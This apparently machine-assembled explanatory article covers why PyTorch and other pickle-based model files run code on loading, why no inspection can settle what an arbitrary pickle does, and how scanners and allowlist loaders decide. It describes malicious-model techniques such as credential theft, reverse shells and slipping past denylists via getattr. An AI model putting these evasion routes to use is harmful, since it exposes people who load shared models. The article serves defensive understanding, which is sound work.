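# Why pickle model files are hard to scan for malicious code, and why using them comes down to trust

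## What is in a pickle model file, and why does loading it run code?

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. While a program is using the model, the weights are held in memory inside objects such as arrays, dictionaries, and instances of classes that a library defines. These objects are lost when the program ends, so saving or sharing the model requires turning them into a sequence of bytes that can be stored on disk, which is called serialization. Turning the bytes back into equivalent objects is called deserialization.

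Pickle, a format that comes with the Python programming language, can store almost any Python object, including instances of classes written after pickle was designed, whereas JSON, a text format common on the web, can store little more than numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries. Python is the main language of machine learning, and PyTorch, one of the leading libraries for building neural networks, uses pickle to save models. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, credit PyTorch's choice with making pickle the industry standard.

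A pickle file is a program for rebuilding a Python object, unlike a JSON file, which only describes data. Loading the file, which Python programmers call unpickling, runs the program's instructions in order. These can include instructions to import and call Python functions, and whoever writes the file chooses which functions.

### The Pickle Machine

The program runs on a small interpreter inside Python, the Pickle Machine. Its fullest description is a long set of comments in the source code of a Python module for taking pickles apart. Each instruction, or opcode, is one byte, and some are followed by an argument, such as a number or a piece of text. The machine executes each opcode once, from first to last, and halts at STOP. It cannot loop, branch or do arithmetic. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count 68 opcodes. Python's maintainers add opcodes but never remove any,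 so that old pickles stay readable.

The machine keeps objects in two places, the stack and the memo. Opcodes add objects to the top of the stack and remove them from the top, and the object on top when the machine reaches STOP is the result of loading the file. The memo is a set of numbered slots. An opcode can store the top object in slot 5, for example, and a later opcode can put it back on the stack. Pickle needs the memo because Python objects often share parts. Without it, a list that holds the same object twice would load as a list of two separate copies.

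Most opcodes only make plain data. *Never a dill moment*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, which wrote a tool for analysing pickles, traces how the machine builds a short list containing a number, a string and a small dictionary. The machine pushes an empty list, a marker and the separate pieces, makes the dictionary from two of the pieces, and then moves everything above the marker into the list. If every opcode were like this, loading a pickle would be about as safe as loading a JSON file.

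A few opcodes give the pickle machine access to the rest of Python. They work with callables, meaning anything Python can call, such as a function or a class.

- GLOBAL has two names after it, a module (a file of Python code) and something inside that module. The machine imports the module if necessary and pushes the function or class it finds there. STACK_GLOBAL does the same with two names that it takes from the stack.
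- REDUCE takes a callable and a tuple of arguments (a fixed sequence of values) off the stack, calls the callable with those arguments, and pushes whatever it returns.
- NEWOBJ takes a class and a tuple of arguments, and uses the class's own `__new__` method to create an instance.
- BUILD takes an object and a saved state and puts the state into the object. If the object's class defines a method with the name `__setstate__`, BUILD calls that method; otherwise it copies the saved values into the object's attributes.

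The REDUCE opcode calls Python functions, which can loop, branch, do arithmetic, open files and use the network. The comments in Python's source list "no function calls" among the machine's limits, but this is true only in the sense that a pickle cannot define its own functions.

Sources differ on which opcodes are dangerous. Ohayon and colleagues list six: GLOBAL, REDUCE, NEWOBJ and three related opcodes that also create instances. *Pickle Scanning*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, lists GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE. Neither list is complete. The first omits STACK_GLOBAL, which does the same thing as GLOBAL, and both omit BUILD, which can call a `__setstate__` method containing any code. GLOBAL is dangerous even when no call follows it, because it can import a module, and Python runs a module's top-level code the first time a program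 imports it.

### A harmless pickle, opcode by opcode

Python's source includes a small test that exercises nearly all of this. The test defines a class, `_Example`, whose instances hold a single value, makes one instance with the value 42, and pickles a list that contains this instance twice. The result is 108 bytes long. The table shows the disassembly in protocol 1, an early binary version of the format. The top of the stack is on the right. The last column gives the memo slot into which a separate opcode, BINPUT, then copies the top object, leaving the stack unchanged.

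| Byte | Opcode | Stack afterwards | Memo slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | EMPTY_LIST | `[]` | 0 |
| 3 | MARK | `[]`, mark | |
| 4 | GLOBAL `copy_reg _reconstructor` | `[]`, mark, `_reconstructor` | 1 |
| 31 | MARK | `[]`, mark, `_reconstructor`, mark | |
| 32 | GLOBAL `pickletools _Example` | `[]`, mark, `_reconstructor`, mark, `_Example` | 2 |
| 56 | GLOBAL `__builtin__ object` | `[]`, mark, `_reconstructor`, mark, `_Example`, `object` | 3 |
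| 78 | NONE | `[]`, mark, `_reconstructor`, mark, `_Example`, `object`, `None` | |
| 79 | TUPLE | `[]`, mark, `_reconstructor`, (`_Example`, `object`, `None`) | 4 |
| 82 | REDUCE | `[]`, mark, blank instance | 5 |
| 85 | EMPTY_DICT | `[]`, mark, blank instance, `{}` | 6 |
| 88 | BINUNICODE `'value'` | `[]`, mark, blank instance, `{}`, `'value'` | 7 |
| 100 | BININT1 `42` | `[]`, mark, blank instance, `{}`, `'value'`, `42` | |
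| 102 | SETITEM | `[]`, mark, blank instance, `{'value': 42}` | |
| 103 | BUILD | `[]`, mark, instance with value 42 | |
| 104 | BINGET `5` | `[]`, mark, instance, the same instance | |
| 106 | APPENDS | `[instance, instance]` | |
| 107 | STOP | empty; the list is the result | |

The callable at byte 4, `_reconstructor`, is a helper in Python's standard library that makes a blank instance of whatever class it receives. The module names `copy_reg` and `__builtin__` date from Python 2, and Python 3 translates them on loading. The next five rows assemble the helper's arguments. At byte 82, REDUCE calls the helper, which runs ordinary Python code because the file names that function and specifies the call. BUILD then fills in the value, and BINGET fetches the finished instance from slot 5 so that it can appear in the list a second time.

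The pickle has `_reconstructor` at byte 4 because Python's own pickling code wrote that name when it saved the object, but the name is just text in a file. Someone could replace it with the name of any other function in any importable module, and REDUCE would call that function with whatever arguments the file supplied. The Pickle Machine does not check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding objects. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module demonstrates this with a hand-written, one-line pickle containing the name of the function that passes commands to the operating system. Loading it runs a command, which in this example only prints a greeting.

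Recent versions of Python write slightly different pickles. Hugging Face shows the 62 bytes Python produces when it saves an instance of a class `Data`, which holds the text "42", using protocol 4, the default from Python 3.8 to 3.13. The file pushes the module name `__main__` and the class name `Data`, and STACK_GLOBAL replaces both names with the class. NEWOBJ uses the class and an empty tuple to create a blank instance, and BUILD fills it from a one-entry dictionary. The file doesn't use REDUCE, but the file still determines which class Python looks up and whose methods Python runs.

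The 62 bytes do not contain the definition of `Data`. Pickle stores functions and classes by name only, so the module that defines them has to be present on the machine that loads the file. Python's designers chose this so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved under the old version. It also means an attacker can call only what the victim already has installed. This limit is weak because, as Hugging Face points out, some of Python's built-in functions execute text as Python code, and any pickle can contain text.

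### Why the format lets a file choose functions

Some objects cannot be restored just by copying back their saved values. The Python documentation gives the example of a class that reads a text file line by line and tracks the line number. An instance holds an open file, which is a connection to the operating system that is lost when the program ends. So the class saves the file's name and the line number, and on loading it reopens the file and reads forward to the right line. Restoring even this harmless object requires running code that opens and reads a file.

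The most general tool for such cases is a method named `__reduce__`. When a program saves an object, pickle calls the object's `__reduce__`, which normally returns a tuple of two to six items. The first is the callable that will create the object on loading, and the second holds its arguments. The rest are optional: a state to restore, items to add to a list or a dictionary, and a function to use in place of `__setstate__`. Pickle writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file, followed by a REDUCE instruction. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary machine-learning library. The library's class for tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) has a `__reduce__` that returns a function for reading weights and a filename. On loading, the function runs, reads the file and returns a tensor.

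`__reduce__` runs on the machine of the person who saves the object, but the callable it returns runs on the machine of the person who loads it. For that call, the file stores only the callable's name and its arguments. It doesn't record which class supplied them, or whether any class did, since anyone can write the bytes by hand, so Python has no basis for refusing an unsuitable function.

This freedom also made pickle popular. Any library can define a new class, specify how to rebuild its instances, and have them work with every program that uses pickle, without needing anything from Python's maintainers. A version of pickle that called no outside functions would be safe, but it couldn't save most of what people use pickle to save.

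### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, which PyTorch writes with the function `torch.save`. According to PyTorch's documentation, the output has been an uncompressed zip archive by default since version 1.6.0. The archive contains a pickle, `data.pkl`, and a folder, `data/`, whose files have numbers as names. Two other entries hold a version number and the byte order of the machine that saved the model.

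PyTorch stores a model's weights outside the pickle, `data.pkl`, as raw blocks of numbers called storages in `data/`. The pickle refers to each storage by a persistent ID, a standard pickle feature for referencing outside objects. When the Pickle Machine reaches one, it passes the ID to a function supplied by the loading program and pushes the result, in this case a storage, onto its stack. For each tensor, `data.pkl` then uses REDUCE to call one of PyTorch's rebuilding functions, with arguments that give the storage and the tensor's shape. A checkpoint of many gigabytes is therefore almost entirely inert numbers, plus a small program that assembles them. Loading a harmless model with several hundred tensors involves several hundred function calls, so imports and calls alone are not evidence of malice.

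PyTorch's maintainers recommend saving only the weights, as a dictionary from names to tensors, rather than the whole model object. An attacker can still put malicious instructions in such a file, because the dictionary is also pickled in `data.pkl`. Ohayon and colleagues write that this option carries no danger of code execution, which overstates its safety if it refers to the file. The protection comes from PyTorch's weights-only loader, which executes only callables from an approved set. This loader has been the default since version 2.6, but a program can switch it off.

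Other model files contain pickles too. Liu and colleagues searched the source code of machine-learning libraries for chains of function calls that begin at a public loading function and end at pickle's, and found them in PyTorch and four other places:

- NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, stores ordinary arrays as raw numbers but falls back on pickle for object arrays, whose elements can be arbitrary Python objects.
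- Joblib, a general utility library that many people use to save models from the scikit-learn library, can wrap its pickles in any of several kinds of compression.
- NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models, packs weights and configuration files together into an archive.
- TensorFlow and its companion Keras, which have file formats of their own, still reach pickle along some routes.

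Part of the reason is that Joblib and NumPy were general-purpose tools before anyone used them for models, and newer frameworks still support the files they produce. A file's name doesn't reliably show its internal structure, because one extension can correspond to several structures. A model's folder may also hold pickles that don't contain weights. For instance, Hugging Face's transformers library automatically saves training settings in a pickle called `training_args.bin`.

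### When the danger became public

Kellas and colleagues date public knowledge of the problem to 2011, as do Ohayon and colleagues, but the archives of Python's mailing lists show that it was known at least eleven years earlier. On 30 August 2000, the developers were discussing a new module for cookies, the small pieces of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and later reads back. Two of the module's classes unpickled whatever the browser sent. Kuchling (2000) wrote that unpickling untrusted data is unsafe, added "(Correct?)", and asked whether the two classes should be removed. Hylton (2000), in *Cookie.py security*, replied the same day that neither pickle nor marshal, a simpler format also under discussion, was safe, and guessed that pickle made attacks easier because it can create instances of arbitrary classes.

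The documentation took longer to change. In October 2001, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (Peters, 2001) passed on a complaint that the manual left the security implications unclear. The Python 2.2 manual's section *3.14.6 Security* then advised against unpickling strings of dubious origin and called the cookie module's default behaviour a huge security hole.

Python 2.2 also had a technical safeguard. The unpickling code refused to call a function unless somebody had marked it as safe. Python's creator, van Rossum (2003), had no faith in this safeguard. In *new features for 2.3?*, written in January 2003, he called trying to unpickle data from an untrusted source "insane, and nothing can help us there". A few weeks later *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), a formal design proposal for the language, announced that the checks would be removed. Van Rossum and Peters explained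 that nobody had done the long code audit needed to justify relying on the checks, and that bugs in version 2.2 made them easy to get around. They concluded that the checks gave "a false sense of security" and that it was better for people to know they were using an insecure format. Python 2.3 replaced the checks with a warning.

Python's *Warn more strongly and clearly about pickle security* (2019), a change to the manual, gave the warning its present form. It now begins: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." It says that malicious data can execute arbitrary code during unpickling, and it rules out unpickling data that could have come from an untrusted source or been tampered with. It suggests using a cryptographic signature to detect tampering and a simpler format such as JSON for untrusted data. Since 2003, the advice has depended on where a pickle came from,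 and the warning does not offer inspecting the contents as a substitute.

### From a stranger's upload to a user's machine

This advice fits poorly with how people now get models. A model hub is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload or download models. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish there only as an ordinary contributor and has no access to the victim's computer. The attacker uploads a model whose pickle includes a harmful call. A user downloads the model and loads it to run it, evaluate it or train it further. The call runs during loading, before the user has given the model any input. The attack does not depend on a bug in Python, because unpickling is designed to import and call whatever the file names.

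Ohayon and colleagues note that the code runs with the permissions of the Python program that loaded the file. On a typical researcher's machine, it can read the user's documents and stored passwords, change or delete files, and open network connections. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials, or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine. Trail of Bits showed how a model can steal files by altering one from PyTorch's official tutorial so that loading it lists the files in the current folder and sends them to a remote server.

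The victim may not notice the attack. Hugging Face's page includes a pickle with an extra call in front of its original contents. Loading it prints a message and then returns the original data intact. A real attacker would leave out the message, and the user would have a working model. Users may not even know they are loading a file, because some software fetches models from a hub without telling them. Cloud services that run customers' models are also at risk, because a customer can upload a malicious file that runs code on the service's machines.

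When Trail of Bits raised its concerns with PyTorch's maintainers, they replied that users were responsible for establishing where other people's models came from and whether they could be trusted. Few users are equipped to do that, and most technical defences rely on lists of callables instead. A denylist names callables considered dangerous and lets everything else through. The scanners that inspect model files on hubs mainly use denylists. An allowlist names acceptable callables and refuses or flags everything else. The weights-only loader uses an allowlist, as did Python 2.2 until its designers gave up on the approach.

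## Why can no inspection settle what an arbitrary pickle will do?

Anyone who checks a pickle against a list of callables has to know which callables the file uses, and whoever wrote the list had to know what those callables do. This involves three separate questions:

- Which names of callables appear in the file?
- Which callables will run when Python loads it?
- What will those calls do?

The answers can differ even for a tiny file, such as the 108-byte pickle from Python's own tests that holds one `_Example` instance twice. Three names appear in it: `_reconstructor`, `_Example` and `object`. REDUCE calls only `_reconstructor`, but that function then calls `object`'s `__new__` method, which the file doesn't mention. Nobody can tell from the 108 bytes alone what BUILD does next, so a reader has to check the source code of `_Example` to see whether the class defines `__setstate__`. It doesn't,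 so BUILD just copies the value 42 into the instance.

### Listing the names

The Pickle Machine executes each opcode once, in order, so a thousand-byte file can execute at most a thousand opcodes. The 108-byte example executes 25. An inspector can therefore write out the whole program without running any of it. The documentation for Python's *pickletools* module recommends its disassembler for pickles from untrusted sources for this reason. Another function in the module returns each opcode in a pickle with its argument and position.

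The names that GLOBAL uses directly follow it as plain text. For STACK_GLOBAL, the inspector must track the stack and the memo to see which two strings are on top. This is straightforward if both strings are in the file.

A pickle can call outside functions, including ones that execute text as code, so it can contain any Python program. If it could not call outside functions, an inspector could simulate the machine up to STOP and examine the finished object. Trail of Bits remark that someone who read only a description of the machine might reasonably conclude that it is not Turing-complete, meaning that it cannot compute everything a general-purpose computer can. This is true only of the opcodes by themselves.

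### Callables without a name in the file

The Pickle Machine treats the result of a call like any other object on the stack. If a call returns text, STACK_GLOBAL can use that text as a name. If a call returns a function, the next REDUCE can call it. In both cases the file need not contain the name of the callable that eventually runs, and an inspector can identify it only by working out what the earlier call returned.

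For example, Python's built-in function `getattr` takes an object and the name of one of its attributes, and returns that attribute, which may be a function. An inspector can look up the attribute without running the file if the name appears there as plain text, but if another call produces the name, the inspector must first evaluate that call. A programmer could write an inspector that evaluates a few simple text functions, but a pickle can call any function installed on the machine. So in general, nobody can tell which callables will run without knowing what the earlier calls do.

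Fickling, the pickle analyser from Trail of Bits, analyses a pickle without executing it. Its version of the Pickle Machine records each call instead of performing it and gives the unknown result a label such as `_var0`. The output is a short, readable Python program equivalent to the pickle. If a later step depends on `_var0`, the user can see the dependence but not the value. Even when Fickling's safety check finds nothing wrong, its message warns that the file may still be unsafe and that nobody should unpickle it if it comes from an untrusted source.

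A pickle file can cause some callables to run without containing their names or a REDUCE for them. According to Python's documentation, the opcodes that add items to a list use the object's own methods for appending if it is a list-like object of another class. The opcodes that fill a dictionary work similarly. Unpickling can also trigger methods that a class defines to intercept reading or setting its attributes. An inspector needs the class's source code to know what these opcodes do.

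A function that a pickle calls can also load material from outside the pickle. Kellas and colleagues found three malicious models that load a further payload while they run, so listing the pickle's instructions does not reveal the harmful part. Two harmless models for MeloTTS, a speech library, similarly load a second pickle when they are first used.

### Rice's theorem and Cohen's virus

The remaining question, what the calls do, is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every file. The most general result of this kind is in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), which considers the set of numbers a program outputs if it runs with no time limit. Rice proved that no general method can tell from a program whether this set has a given property, such as containing the number 7, unless the property holds for every program's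 set or for none.

The theorem is about numbers, but it also applies to harmful actions if each action is given a number. Suppose the machine's files, clock and network are fixed, and every request a program could make to the operating system has a number, such as deleting a certain file or connecting to a certain address. A program's output is then the numbers of the requests it makes. Let *k* be the number of a forbidden request. Some programs make request *k* and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no inspector can always tell which do. The same holds for pickles, because a pickle can contain any Python program.

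Suppose an inspector *D* could read any pickle and always report correctly whether loading it leads to request *k*. For any program *P* that makes no requests itself, someone could write a pickle that runs *P* and then makes request *k*. Loading that pickle leads to *k* exactly when *P* finishes, so *D* could determine whether any such program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs (the halting problem is undecidable), so *D* cannot exist.

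Another theorem in Rice's paper shows that one can list all the programs whose output contains *k*, by running every program side by side and writing down each one as soon as *k* appears. An observer can therefore confirm that a pickle makes the forbidden request by waiting until it does. But no general method can confirm that a pickle never will, because combining the two methods would produce the inspector that cannot exist.

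Fred Cohen, who did the first academic work on computer viruses, reached a similar conclusion about them by a different argument. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) assumed that some procedure *D* could always tell whether a program is a virus, and described a program that applies *D* to itself. If *D* classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, and so is not a virus. If *D* classifies it as not a virus, the program infects other programs, and so is one, which means *D* is wrong in both cases. The equivalent pickle is a file whose code runs the inspector on the file itself and does harm only if the inspector classifies the file as harmless.

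Cohen's argument is narrower than Rice's theorem, but it supplies, for each inspector, a particular program that the inspector misjudges. Cohen also pointed out the converse, that each virus has a detector that can catch it. One of Cohen's sample viruses marks infected files with the line 1234567, and a detector that looks for this line will catch it. An attacker who knows about the detector can then evade it by changing the line to 123456.

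Both results concern methods that must work for every program. They don't imply that any particular file is beyond analysis, and Rice remarked that there will of course be special methods for particular functions. Anyone who knows Python can read `_reconstructor`, which is a few lines long, and see what it does to an `_Example`.

Real computers have limited memory, unlike the machines in the theorems, but predicting what an arbitrary program will do on them is still impractical. The program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, so a long enough simulation would show which. But one gigabyte of memory has more than 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, and nobody can wait for a simulation that may have to go through that many. Simulating only the first minute is feasible, but hostile code can delay its attack for longer than that. It may not even run during loading.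 Kellas and colleagues list as a possible attack a file that replaces one of the model's methods, so that the attacker's code runs when the user calls that method.

### The same file on different machines

Even if an inspector could work out everything a pickle does on one machine, the verdict might be wrong for another. A pickle stores callables only by name, so the code that Python runs depends on what is installed there. For example, one version of a library might have a function that reads a settings file as text, while a later version has a function of the same name that executes the settings as code. The same pickle can then be harmless under the old version and harmful under the new one. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) made the underlying point about programs and data in general, that "information only has meaning in its interpretation".

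Names shift in this way among ordinary models. One model that Kellas and colleagues tested, made with the audio library PyAnnote, uses a class from an older version of the library. The newer version keeps only an empty stand-in under the same name so that old files still load. Some models for the image-recognition library YOLOv5 refer to a class as `models.common.Conv` and to others by names that begin with `yolov5`. Many projects could have a folder called `models`, so the name `models.common.Conv` alone is not enough to identify which project's code it refers to.

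Attackers can also exploit the gap. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) note in *ShadowPickle* that existing scanners do not check the Python environment, where a trusted name may refer to altered code.

Even two machines with identical software can get different results from the same pickle. Trail of Bits points out that code in a pickle could alter the model according to the time of day, the time zone, or the computer's name, language setting or network address. Loading the file on a test machine shows only how it behaves on that machine at that time. A scanning service could state which library versions its verdict covers, but a model hub cannot know what its users have installed.

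### The same call in honest and hostile files

Even someone who knew exactly what a file would do on the user's machine would still have to judge whether that behaviour was malicious. A hostile pickle can use `getattr` to reach a dangerous function, but Python's own pickling code also writes `getattr` into files. In protocols before version 4, it does this to save anything defined inside a class, because the older opcodes can only refer to things at the top level of a module. A scanner that flags every `getattr` will therefore flag files that Python produced in the normal way, while one that ignores `getattr` leaves attackers a route to other functions.

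The same goes for larger operations. The file-reading class in Python's documentation reopens its file during unpickling, and a pickle that steals passwords also opens a file. The two differ in which file they open and what they do with the contents, and whether those actions are acceptable depends on what the user wanted.

Cohen ran into this difficulty with viruses, because "the services used by a virus are legitimate in legitimate uses". A compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable programs, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Cohen also described a virus that, with the user's permission, compresses the programs it infects, and estimated that it could save over half the disk space those programs use. Some users might want this virus even though it spreads like any other.

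In practice, somebody has to know what a model's library is supposed to do to judge whether its pickle is safe. Kellas and colleagues give the example of `ner-english-fast`, a model with over a million downloads that finds the names of people and places in English text. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. To establish that the model is harmless, the researchers went through its operations by hand, then read the source code of its library, flair, to check that a flair model ought to contain such operations. They note that doing this for every model would be a lot of work for every user.

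### Refusing everything unlisted

The best objection to this is that nobody needs a perfect inspector. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility results are a reason to redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice. The theorems rule out a method that always gives an answer and is never wrong. But a method that always gives an answer and errs only by rejecting harmless files is possible, and is called a safe approximation.

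An allowlist is the obvious way to build a restricted loader. Whenever the Pickle Machine requests a callable, the loader checks whether its name is on the list. This check is quick, and it applies to the final name even if an earlier call produced it. The example in Python's documentation permits five harmless built-in types, such as `range` and `set`, and stops with an error at anything else. A stricter loader could forbid imports altogether. The list must leave out functions like `getattr`, which can put another function on the stack without a request for the loader to check. With that precaution, the loader can limit which callables the file uses without predicting what the file will do.

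Cohen had considered the same idea for viruses. A system that can only display files cannot spread an infection, and Cohen thought that such restrictions might suit a mail system or a fixed database, but not a machine used to develop software. Model files fall between these cases. Kellas and colleagues measured how often restricted loaders refuse harmless models, using 252 models from Hugging Face that they judged harmless, made with 16 libraries. PyTorch's weights-only loader, which has one fixed allowlist by default, refused 95 of them, or 37.7%. PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, uses a separate allowlist for each library and refused 51, or 20.2%.

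| Library | Distinct names in the models | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve libraries together | 3 to 5 per library | 157 | 157 | 155 |
| flair (text) | 34 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 18 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 28 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 63 | 51 | 0 | 15 |

The fixed list caused problems for only four libraries, whose models contain many more names than the others. A short list was enough for the other twelve. The study covered only libraries that define their own model classes, so the 37.7% figure doesn't apply to models in general. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offer only pickles, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the weights-only loader would refuse. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

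These refusals can also undo the protection. A user who needs a flair model will probably not give it up because a loader rejects it, and flair's loading function turns off the weights-only loader so that its models will load. According to Kellas and colleagues, pressure from users leads library maintainers to do this. Users then depend on scanners and their own judgement again.

A longer list reduces the refusals, but someone has to decide what to add. PickleBall derives its lists automatically from each library's source code, which requires predicting how Python programs behave, and that is the original problem. Its lists include names the models don't use and omit some they do. For flair, PickleBall permits 1,186 names, although the models contain only 34, and some of those 34 are still missing. To limit the damage from permitting too much, PickleBall keeps a much shorter list of callables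 that a file may actually call, 62 for flair. When a name is missing, it inserts a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder.

An allowlist is also safe only if every callable on it is harmless with any arguments a file might supply and in any combination with the others. Rice's theorem applies to these callables too, but checking them is much easier because a reviewer has to understand only a limited number of known functions, not every program that anyone might write. The work still grows with the list, and Python's developers abandoned their own safeguard in 2003 because it had not had such a review. The reviewer must also assume that the names on the list refer to the same code on the user's machine that was reviewed, and Kellas and colleagues do assume that nobody has tampered with the library.

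The weights-only loader and PickleBall both blocked all 84 malicious models in the researchers' tests. Of those models, 82 came from earlier scans of Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. None was built to do harm using only permitted callables, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who tries that. Trail of Bits asserts that people can almost always get around restrictions on unpickling, but gives no example. Kellas and colleagues compare the danger to a known technique in which attackers misuse functions a program already contains instead of bringing in their own code. They knew of no such attack on either loader in 2025, and they left open whether one is possible.

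## How do pickle scanners reach a verdict?

A scanner has to give a verdict on every file, even though no method can always be right. Each scanner uses a few facts about the file and ignores the rest, so two scanners can disagree without either having a bug.

An unknown user uploaded a harmless test file named `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl` to Hugging Face. FP stands for false positive, a harmless file that a scanner flags. Scanners on the site marked the file unsafe. JFrog (2025), a software company with its own scanner, traced the alarm to one call, `getattr(Detect, 'forward')`. `Detect` is a class from YOLO, a family of programs that find objects in images, and `forward` is the method that processes an image. The call looks up this method but does not run it.

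### Denylists: PickleScan and ModelScan

Matthieu Maitre of Microsoft started PickleScan, an open-source scanner. Hugging Face already had an internal tool that did the same job, and joined forces with Maitre. PickleScan works in four steps:

1. It finds the pickles in its input, which can be a file, a folder, a web address or a repository on Hugging Face. For a PyTorch checkpoint, it opens the zip archive to get at `data.pkl`.
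2. It reads the opcodes in order without executing them.
3. It collects the module and name of each callable that the pickle would import.
4. It looks up each name in a denylist. If at least one is there, it reports the file as infected.

PickleScan's page on PyPI, Python's package index, is titled *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* and demonstrates this on a model called `totally-harmless-model`. PickleScan finds an import of `eval`, a built-in function that executes text as Python code, and reports one infected file and one "dangerous global", meaning an imported name on the denylist. The page, which covered version 1.0.4 in June 2026, also lists three exit codes, the numbers PickleScan returns to the program that started it: 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some, and 2 if the scan failed. A program that blocks only files with code 1 will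 therefore let through files that PickleScan failed to scan.

ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, also compares a file's contents with known unsafe code, but covers more file formats. It grades each finding on a scale from CRITICAL to LOW, according to SourcePulse's *modelscan by protectai*. The grades help a user decide which findings to look at first, but they don't show what a particular call does.

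By step 4, the scanner has kept only the names and discarded the arguments, the order of the calls, and any record of what the file does with their results. The denylists contain `getattr`, so this rule marks the test file as unsafe. The verdict would be the same whether the file looked up `forward` or a function that runs operating system commands.

The list also limits what these tools can catch. When someone reports another dangerous function, PickleScan's maintainers add its name to the list, and users get the new entry when they update. Until then, the fourth step does not flag the function as dangerous.

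### Names on neither list

Most imports in pickles are not on any denylist, and most of those are harmless. A scanner can keep a second list, of safe names, to separate approved imports from ones nobody has considered. Ohayon and colleagues point out that PickleScan's source code does this, and rates each import as safe, suspicious or unsafe. Imports on neither list are rated suspicious.

A "suspicious" rating means only that the name is unfamiliar. It applies to both a class from a library released last week and a dangerous function that no maintainer has heard of. PickleScan has no exit code for this rating, so a program that reads only the exit code cannot distinguish a file full of unfamiliar names from one whose names are all on the safe list.

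Hugging Face shows these ratings on its site, which lists a pickle's imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes the site's colours at the time. Functions such as `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, were red. Imports that Hugging Face considered less likely to be malicious, including PyTorch's ordinary function for rebuilding tensors, were yellow, orange or grey.

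For the test file, a user would see `getattr` among the dangerous imports and `Detect` somewhere in the list, but not the word `forward`, because the display lists imports but not arguments. The user would have reason to worry but too little information to tell whether the file is safe. Hugging Face says that it does not actively audit Python packages, that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

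The same page proposes a stricter rule, an allowlist kept in a text file. The list could contain patterns such as `numpy.*`, which would approve every function in NumPy, including any that nobody has reviewed.

### Fickling: reading the reconstructed program

Fickling keeps each call's arguments. It simulates the Pickle Machine to produce a Python program equivalent to the pickle. This program takes the form of a syntax tree, in which each call has separate branches for the function and its arguments. Fickling then applies a set of rules to the tree.

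Some of the rules cover imports, as in PickleScan. Another covers calls whose results the program never uses. A harmless pickle calls functions to make parts of the object it is rebuilding, so a call with an unused result is odd and may be there only for its effect on the machine. Hugging Face's example of a pickle that prints a message before returning the original data contains such a call.

Fickling combines its findings into a single verdict for the file. DefectDojo, which makes software for tracking security problems, lists five possible verdicts, none of them simply "safe": LIKELY_SAFE, SUSPICIOUS, LIKELY_UNSAFE, LIKELY_OVERTLY_MALICIOUS and OVERTLY_MALICIOUS.

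A scanner can recover a call's arguments and still make little use of them in its rules. CERN's *fickling 0.1.11*, released in May 2026, includes documentation with a sample verdict of OVERTLY_MALICIOUS for a file that calls `eval` on the text `[5, 6, 7, 8]` and does nothing with the result. Evaluating that text just makes a list of four numbers. Fickling flags the file because it calls `eval` at all and because the result is unused. This is sensible, since legitimate model files have little reason to call `eval`, but the rule still depends mainly on the function's name.

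The ordinary check also depends on a denylist of modules, as the security advisory GitLab's *GHSA-r48f-3986-4f9c* (2026) confirms. In September 2025, Trail of Bits, in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, announced an alternative that uses an allowlist. The company's engineers argued that no denylist could ever name every dangerous function in every Python library. They examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, found that most used the same few imports, and put the harmless ones on the list. An import counts as harmless only if it meets four conditions:

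- It cannot execute code or lead to code being executed, in any form.
- It cannot get or set the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to objects that Python has already loaded.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

The second condition rules out `getattr`, so this version of Fickling also rejects the test file. PickleScan and the allowlist reach the same verdict here, but their verdicts would differ for a function that nobody has considered. PickleScan would label it suspicious but not count it as malware, while the allowlist would reject it.

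Fickling applies its allowlist when a program loads a file. A programmer turns this on by adding one line at the start of the program. Fickling then acts as a restricted loader, though people usually discuss it alongside the scanners. A user who is sure that a refused file is safe can add its imports to the list. Fickling can also check a file without loading it.

JFrog's scanner examines the arguments more closely, and clears the test file. It first looks for code that would run during loading. It then extracts this code, decompiles it if necessary, converts it to a standard form, and discards findings that match harmless uses. In the test file, the finding is line 8,627 of the reconstructed program, where the result of `getattr(Detect, 'forward')` is assigned to `_var7814`. JFrog dismisses it because object-detection models routinely retrieve this method. Somebody using Fickling could make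 the same judgement, but would have to look through more than 8,000 lines to be confident about the whole file.

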